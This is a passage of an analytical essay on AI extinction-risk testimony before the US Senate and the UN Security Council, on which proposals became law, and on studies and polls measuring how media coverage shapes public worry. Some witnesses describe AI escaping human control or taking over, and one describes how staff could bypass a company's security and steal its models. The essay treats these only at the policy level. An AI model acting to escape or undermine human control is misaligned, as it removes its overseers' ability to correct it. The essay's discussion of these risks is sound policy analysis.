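Amodei divided the risks into short, medium and long term. He put models that might threaten humanity in the long-term group but focused on the medium-term risks. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that Anthropic had found AI could already supply part of it, though unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all of it within two to three years. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. This gives his forecast some support but is far from showing that AI could supply all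 the missing knowledge.

Bengio said that he and others now thought human-level AI might be a few years or decades away, and that five years would be too short to prepare. He asked senators to think about four things that determine how dangerous a system is:

- who has access to it
- whether it acts as intended
- how capable it is
- how much it can affect, directly or through people

This list is more useful to a legislator than a probability of doom, because legislation can address each item separately. For instance, a government might limit a system's internet access without knowing how to align the system.

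Russell asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He said that engineers do not know what objectives a language model has, since it learns by imitating people and probably absorbs human goals. He said the field had responded to Alan Turing's 1951 warning as if humanity had received an e-mail from approaching aliens and replied, "Humanity is currently out of the office."

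Blumenthal continued the joke, saying that people had to be back in the office to answer the e-mail. He then asked all three witnesses about the 2024 election. Hawley followed with questions about Google's investment in Anthropic, and Klobuchar asked about fake political videos. Although the witnesses had raised loss of control, the senators returned to subjects on which they already had bills.

People who worried about extinction were pleased with the hearings. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, found a surprising amount of discussion of extinction. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws, praised senators and witnesses for their substance.

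Seven weeks later, on 12 September, senators heard from a sceptic. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, lists the witnesses as Brad Smith of Microsoft, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Dally testified that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was science fiction, because an AI is a program limited by its training, its inputs and its outputs. That argument is less reassuring now that companies give AI agents tools and access to the internet. The next day the heads of the leading AI companies met senators at the first AI Insight Forum, which was private and not televised.

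### Former insiders, then China

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard four people who had left AI companies or their boards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the public did not realise how seriously the companies took the goal of building machines as clever as people. She said many of the people doing this work believed success could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, thought such a system could arrive in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models.

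Hearings are good at producing evidence like Saunders's claim about security. He described something he had seen, OpenAI could dispute it, and an inspector could have checked it. None of this was true of his forecast. The other two witnesses, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, talked more about harms that were already happening.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race", and the other witnesses came from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. None of the witnesses had come to argue for slowing down. Much of the discussion was about staying ahead of China and building enough data centres and power stations.

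Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval in advance, as he said Europe did. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had proposed that an agency license powerful models and that the models pass tests before release. OpenAI's systems had become much more capable since then, which by his original reasoning made licensing more urgent, even if he had always meant it for future systems. A defender could still say that Cruz had asked about heavy-handed rules. The chair's question had also changed, from how Congress should control AI to how America could win.

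### The Security Council, September 2026

Altman and Amodei gave their starkest official warnings at the United Nations on 23 September 2026. Speakers at a Security Council briefing face less pressure than witnesses at a Senate hearing, because they deliver prepared statements and governments respond with statements of their own. Nobody could press Altman on what he meant, as Marcus had done in the Senate.

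He was more explicit this time. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* adds his explanation that AI might develop too fast for people to understand what was happening or step in. He still presented himself as a moderate. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him warning against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", and promising a "middle path".

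Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk "to humanity as a whole". He asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for countries to verify one another's commitments, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for alerting other countries to serious incidents. He began with the ban because he thought every country could support it. But a treaty has outlawed biological weapons since 1975 without any inspectors to enforce it, so verification is harder to achieve and more important than the ban.

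Bengio, who also addressed the Council, told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race". He called the race "the product of choices" that the companies themselves had made, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman partly agreed, saying that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required. If both men meant this, they could have started without the Council's permission, though each would still have had to worry about the other.

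Clément Delangue of Hugging Face drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. He said it had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American ones had too many restrictions, and he called for more open-source AI. His experience is a problem for anyone who wants to limit access, because a safeguard that stops an attacker may also stop the victim. Bengio had asked the Senate in 2023 to prevent the release of more large models that anyone could adapt.

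Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right and promised to put AI safety at the centre of the G20 when Britain took over its presidency the next year. But the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global bodies to govern it. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" the day before. Altman and Amodei's own government could block the help they were asking for, because the United States has a veto in the Security Council.

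Outlets chose different frames for the briefing in their headlines. Borenstein and Peltz's report emphasized a risk "to all humanity", Yeni Şafak's focused on the possibility of one country or company controlling AI, and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quoted the milder "We are at a crossroads".

### What the witnesses wanted and what became law

| Witness | On catastrophe | Main requests |
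|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | AI could "go quite wrong" | Licences, safety tests, outside audits |
| Montgomery, May 2023 | Did not discuss extinction | Rules for risky uses, through existing agencies |
| Marcus, May 2023 | Long-term risk needs attention, but lies and unreliable systems come first | Safety review before release, national and global agencies |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Autonomous models might threaten humanity, but biological attacks are more imminent | Control of the chip supply, testing, money for research on testing |
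| Bengio, July 2023 | People may lose control of superhuman AI | Licences, much more safety research, defences against rogue AI |
| Russell, July 2023 | Machines may take control | A kill switch, product recalls, a right to know when one is talking to a machine |
| Toner, September 2024 | Many insiders think extinction is possible | Openness, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Advanced AI could carry out cyber-attacks or help make biological weapons | Independent testing, protection for whistleblowers |
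| Altman, May 2025 | Spoke mostly about benefits and competition | Light federal rules, more data centres and power |
| Altman, September 2026 | People could lose control of the future | International cooperation, decisions by elected governments |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A risk to all humanity if managed badly | A ban on AI-made biological weapons, verification, common tests, incident alerts |
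| Bengio, September 2026 | The dangers are "real and imminent" | Binding international rules |

The licensing proposal got the most attention but did not become law. Blumenthal and Hawley included it in an outline for legislation in September 2023, but Congress had not created a licensing agency when Altman went to the United Nations three years later.

The clearest link between testimony and a bill concerns Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. In July 2023 Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had written a bill to deny AI companies this protection "based on that feedback" from witnesses. But Blumenthal had told the May hearing that he had wanted to abolish Section 230 some 15 years earlier, and Hawley had proposed the change to the witnesses himself, so the testimony supported something both senators already wanted. Cruz blocked Hawley's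 attempt to pass the bill in the Senate that December.

President Biden went further than Congress with an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to report safety tests on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This was one of the thresholds Altman had suggested to the subcommittee, but other people had been proposing such thresholds too, so his answer was not necessarily the source. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

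Some of the witnesses' requests to Congress became law elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, as Russell wanted, but the European Commission had proposed this in 2021, two years before he asked the Senate for it. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill 12 days after Toner and Saunders testified. A year later he signed a narrower one, which protects employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Both witnesses had asked Congress for such protection, but Saunders had also campaigned for it publicly with other former employees, so it is hard to attribute the law to the hearing.

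## Audience size and evidence of effect

Broadcasters, streaming services and cinemas count their audiences in different units, and these figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A few researchers have tested that directly, mostly with news items and headlines.

### What an audience figure counts

Each video platform sets how long a video must play to count as a view. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, so the more than 150 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post include people who scrolled past it.

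A ratings company estimates television audiences by recording what a panel of households watches and scaling the result up to the whole country. If ten million people each watch half of a programme, its average audience is five million.

Netflix counted a household as having watched *The Social Dilemma* after two minutes of viewing. Since 2023 it has calculated views by dividing the total hours watched by the running time, so two people who each stop halfway through a film count as one view.

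Cinemas report money, which has to be converted into people.

### *The AI Doc* in tickets

*The AI Doc* took $1,271,825 in its first 14 days in 786 American cinemas, according to The Numbers, a box-office database. The average adult ticket in the United States cost just over $13 in the summer of 2026, as reported by Mondello (2026), in *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing*. Fortune (2026) gives a lower average, $10.83, for the Cinemark chain that spring. The two prices give a range:

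$1,271,825 ÷ $13 ≈ 98,000 tickets

$1,271,825 ÷ $10.83 ≈ 117,000 tickets

That is about nine to eleven people per cinema per day. Takings fell 61 per cent in the second weekend. Other documentaries were struggling too. The A.V. Club's *You Can See Everything is making box office history* (2026) described a "historically tough time" for documentaries, although the film in its headline was setting records.

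The table compares the number of these tickets with the view count of Sam Harris's TED talk and the usual audience of *60 Minutes* in the autumn when it interviewed Geoffrey Hinton. The last row assumes that everyone stayed to the end and that Harris spoke for the full 18 minutes TED allows.

| | *The AI Doc* in cinemas | Harris's TED talk | *60 Minutes* report on Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience figure | 98,000–117,000 tickets | 6.2 million views | 7.3–9 million average audience |
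| Period | 14 days | Nearly eight years | One evening |
| Length | 104 minutes | 18 minutes at most | 13 minutes |
| Hours of viewing, at most | 170,000–204,000 | 1.9 million | 1.6–1.95 million |

The talk has more than 50 views for every ticket, but only about ten times as many hours of viewing. Even the hours do not give a fair ranking, for several reasons:

- A ticket admits one person once, while a view can be a repeat or an accidental click, and an average audience is an estimate from a panel.
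- The film's figure leaves out everyone who later watched at home.
- People who bought a ticket had chosen a film about AI. Many *60 Minutes* viewers had sat down for the programme and would have watched whatever was on it.
- Neither end of the *60 Minutes* range is for the Hinton edition itself.

### Noticing, believing and acting

A programme can affect its viewers in at least three ways. It may make them aware of AI as a possible cause of human extinction, change their estimate of the risk, or prompt them to act, for example by writing to a legislator. One effect need not lead to another. A viewer may hear of the danger for the first time and find it ridiculous. Another who already puts the risk at 10 per cent may join a campaign without changing that estimate.

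The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, tested the first two effects in April 2023. It recruited 350 Americans online, split them into seven groups of 50, and gave each group one real news item. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would do so.

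About half of the participants added AI to their list or moved it up after the items from *The Economist*, CNBC and CNN and after Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*. About 30 per cent did so after a Fox News video and after a Fox News article. Yudkowsky's essay raised the average probability estimate most, by 11 percentage points, compared with about 9 for CNN and CNBC and 4 for the Fox article. Another *TIME* article, which the group's founder co-wrote, also raised it by only about 4 points, so the group does not seem to have favoured its own work.

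The group suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since more than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, *TIME* and *The Economist*, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox. But the items also differed in what they said and who said it. With 50 people per item, the difference between 48 and 30 per cent is nine people, which could be chance.

A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group that saw no warning. Participants answered a question about extinction, read an article on AI and extinction, and then answered the same question again, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown how many participants still listed AI a month later.

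Wilson ran a smaller pilot in which people spent three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent more supportive of federal regulation. This is weaker evidence than comparing answers from before and after, because people are poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed.

### A talk at Harvard

No experiment on *The AI Doc*, *The A.I. Dilemma* or any of the TED talks on extinction appears to have been published. The closest equivalent is a survey at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers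 of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after.

The average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, partly because of the answer format. People chose from seven ranges, and a few of them moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" can shift the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

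People who knew less beforehand moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so their starting points do not explain why the newcomers' estimates moved more. The newcomers may have learned something the others already knew, or they may have had less practice at finding flaws in an argument. The fall among experts comes from two people.

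At the same event, the share of people who agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of two or three people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73 to 85 per cent. People who go out on a weekday evening to hear a speaker who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlike a television audience, and the speaker was also one of the two researchers measuring the talk's persuasiveness. The researchers acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that listeners may have felt pressure to agree. The survey had no later round, so its results, too, are immediate reactions.

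### Whether extinction stories distract

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction takes attention away from algorithmic harm. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argued that the first concern should be the suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies can cause, and that work on present problems would also reduce the long-term risk. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told a Lisbon conference in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today", through unemployment and surveillance among other things.

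Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint with three online experiments and 10,800 people. The experiments worked as follows:

1. They took real headlines and opening paragraphs about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the stories would differ in content but not in tone.
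2. They assigned people to read five items about extinction, five about present harms or five about benefits. A control group read nothing.
3. Everyone then answered questions about each kind of outcome. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing it. The second asked instead how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter, and the third asked all three questions.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

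Reading about extinction raised people's average rating of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point while everyone else stays the same. The effect is modest, but five headlines take perhaps a minute to read.

If the critics are right, the same stories should have lowered concern about present harms. They seemed to in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three or four would pass the usual significance test by luck. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment had more participants, each of whom rated every statement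 instead of one drawn at random. There, ratings of present harms rose by 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

The uncertainty around 0.11 runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment very unlikely but does not rule out a small one. People in every group of the third experiment, including those who had just read about extinction, rated present harms as more likely than extinction.

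This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. It does not show what happens after years of coverage or a 104-minute film, because the researchers measured opinions only once, right after the reading. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

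The complaint also applies to institutions, which the experiments did not test. A person can worry about two things at once, but a news programme that runs a seven-minute item about Coxon can't use those minutes for a tenant fighting face recognition, and a foundation can spend a grant only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against distraction in individuals, but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

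Evidence from television and politics is mixed on whether talk of extinction crowds out nearer concerns. When Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell told senators about loss of control, the senators asked about elections and fake videos, so it did not crowd them out there. But in September 2026, news programmes gave a great deal of time to one resignation. Researchers could test for crowding out at the institutional level by measuring how much airtime, money and legislation went to algorithmic harm before and after each wave of extinction coverage.

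### From worry to action

Evidence on whether people take action is the most limited, and it is discouraging for people who make films about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised people most, and messages about existential risk mobilised them least.

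They suggest three reasons: people push away thoughts of their own death, they underestimate anything that keeps doubling, as AI's abilities have, and an extinction story contains nothing from the listener's own life. Daniel Roher dealt with the last problem in *The AI Doc* by asking whether it was a good time to have a child. The finding also helps explain why the seven principles the Center for Humane Technology offered his viewers do not mention extinction.

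A message test still measures how people respond to a message, and a response is easier to get than a letter to Congress. A better measure would be whether people did something that took time or money. The campaign website shown at the end of Roher's film could have provided this if its owners had published how many visitors came from the film and what they did next.

### Polls in 2023 and after

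The wording of a poll about AI and extinction can affect its results more than its date does. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the 2023 AIMS survey, 47.9 per cent of Americans agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5 per cent agreed with both statements, perhaps because some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

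The Existential Risk Observatory asked an open question, so respondents had to think of their own answers. Otto, who reported the results, counted people as aware only if they named AI, robots or computers among the three causes of extinction they thought most likely. In April 2023, 12 per cent did, about a quarter of the AIMS figure. Both figures can be right, because many people will agree that AI is dangerous even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

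| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | July 2023 | Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | The same statement | About 40% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | December 2022 | Named AI unprompted | 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | April 2023 | Named AI unprompted | 12% |
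| Existential Risk Observatory | April 2024 | Named AI unprompted | 15% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Latest survey | Named AI unprompted | 24% |

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. The student association at Harvard asked 273 undergraduates about the same statement and found much less agreement, so the wording cannot explain the institute's high figure. The voters may have been more worried than the students, or more willing to call a danger a priority when a pollster named it.

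Otto calls his method rough and says some participants do not take the questions seriously, but each survey asked the same question, so the trend is more informative than any single figure. Each survey had about 300 participants, so the rise from 12 to 15 per cent could be chance, but the rise from 15 to 24 per cent almost certainly is not. The smallest rise came in the year from April 2023 to April 2024, when hundreds of technology leaders signed the extinction statement and *60 Minutes* interviewed Hinton.

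General unease about AI followed a different course. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, then was 51 per cent a year later and 50 per cent in June 2025. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024. Neither question is specifically about extinction, so a person could become calmer about chatbots at work while growing more worried about superintelligence.

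Google Trends sets a search term's busiest moment at 100 and scales the rest to match, so a jump to 100 after a broadcast may represent very few searches. The data also don't show whether a search came from a frightened viewer or a pupil doing homework.

### Why timing is not enough

The 14-point rise Pew measured came in the eight months that included *The A.I. Dilemma*, John Oliver's first segment on AI, *60 Minutes* on Google and most of the interviews about Hinton's resignation. The same months brought GPT-4, the pause letter and many people's first conversation with a chatbot. Any of these could have caused the rise, and they also caused one another, since producers book guests when a new product or incident makes the subject topical. In September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and the broadcasts about both came close together, and President Trump's dismissal of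 the danger gave people a political reason to take sides.

Even a very persuasive broadcast would barely register in a national poll. Suppose *60 Minutes* had nine million viewers and newly worried a third of them. That is three million people out of about 265 million American adults:

3,000,000 ÷ 265,000,000 ≈ 1.1%

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would probably not detect the change in opinion after a programme. It would not detect any effect from the cinema run of *The AI Doc*, because a sample of that size would include, on average, fewer than one person who had bought a ticket. The lack of a jump in the polls after a programme is therefore not evidence that the programme failed.

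Researchers could measure a film's effect by recruiting several thousand people and paying a random half to watch it. They would survey both groups beforehand, the next day and three months later. New AI products and incidents would affect both groups equally, so any difference would be due to the film.

### From one appearance to the next

Some broadcasts may have mattered more for who watched them than for their effect on a mass audience. The clearest example involves Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, whom *The Social Dilemma* made familiar to millions. Their talk *The A.I. Dilemma* adapted that film's title and extended its argument from social media feeds to chatbots. The producers of *The AI Doc* say the talk gave them their subject.

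In an article for WTOP News, the Associated Press gives another starting point, saying that the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and *Navalny* began discussing a collaboration on the Oscars circuit. This is compatible with the other account, which explains the choice of subject rather than the partnership. The Center for Humane Technology lists all three works on its website and bills the film as "featuring CHT Co-Founders". Before the film's release, Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped it would be "kind of like ‘An Inconvenient Truth’ or ‘The Social Dilemma’ for AI".

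Muldowney and Emily Bender wrote that most of the film's experts "seem to have been culled from the 2023 TIME 100AI list". An overlap between the list and the film's experts would not prove this, because a magazine and a film-maker who both want the best-known people in AI will choose many of the same names. The producer Ted Tremper had six early contacts who helped him reach other people, and they are a better-documented source of names.

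Other links vary in strength:

| Earlier appearance | Later appearance | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| *iHuman*, 2019 | *The Guardian*'s short film *Ilya*, 2023 | The short reuses the interviews |
| Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*, March 2023 | Peter Doocy's question at the White House the next day | Doocy repeated its warning |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Interviews on CNN, CBS and *The Daily Show* | The programmes booked him because of it |
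| Tristan Harris's "narrow path", TED, 2025 | Roher's "narrow path", 2026 | Same phrase, and Harris is in Roher's film |
| Sam Harris's ants, TED, 2016 | Elon Musk's anthill, *Do You Trust This Computer?*, 2018 | Resemblance only |

Similarity between two ant comparisons is weak evidence that one came from the other. Stephen Hawking had already compared humanity to an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project in 2015, so Musk could have taken the image from him or from someone else.

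A single influential viewer can also matter more than a large audience. Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that President Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Biden signed his executive order on AI that month. His staff had started work on it well before then, so the film may have added to his concern but cannot have been the origin of the order.
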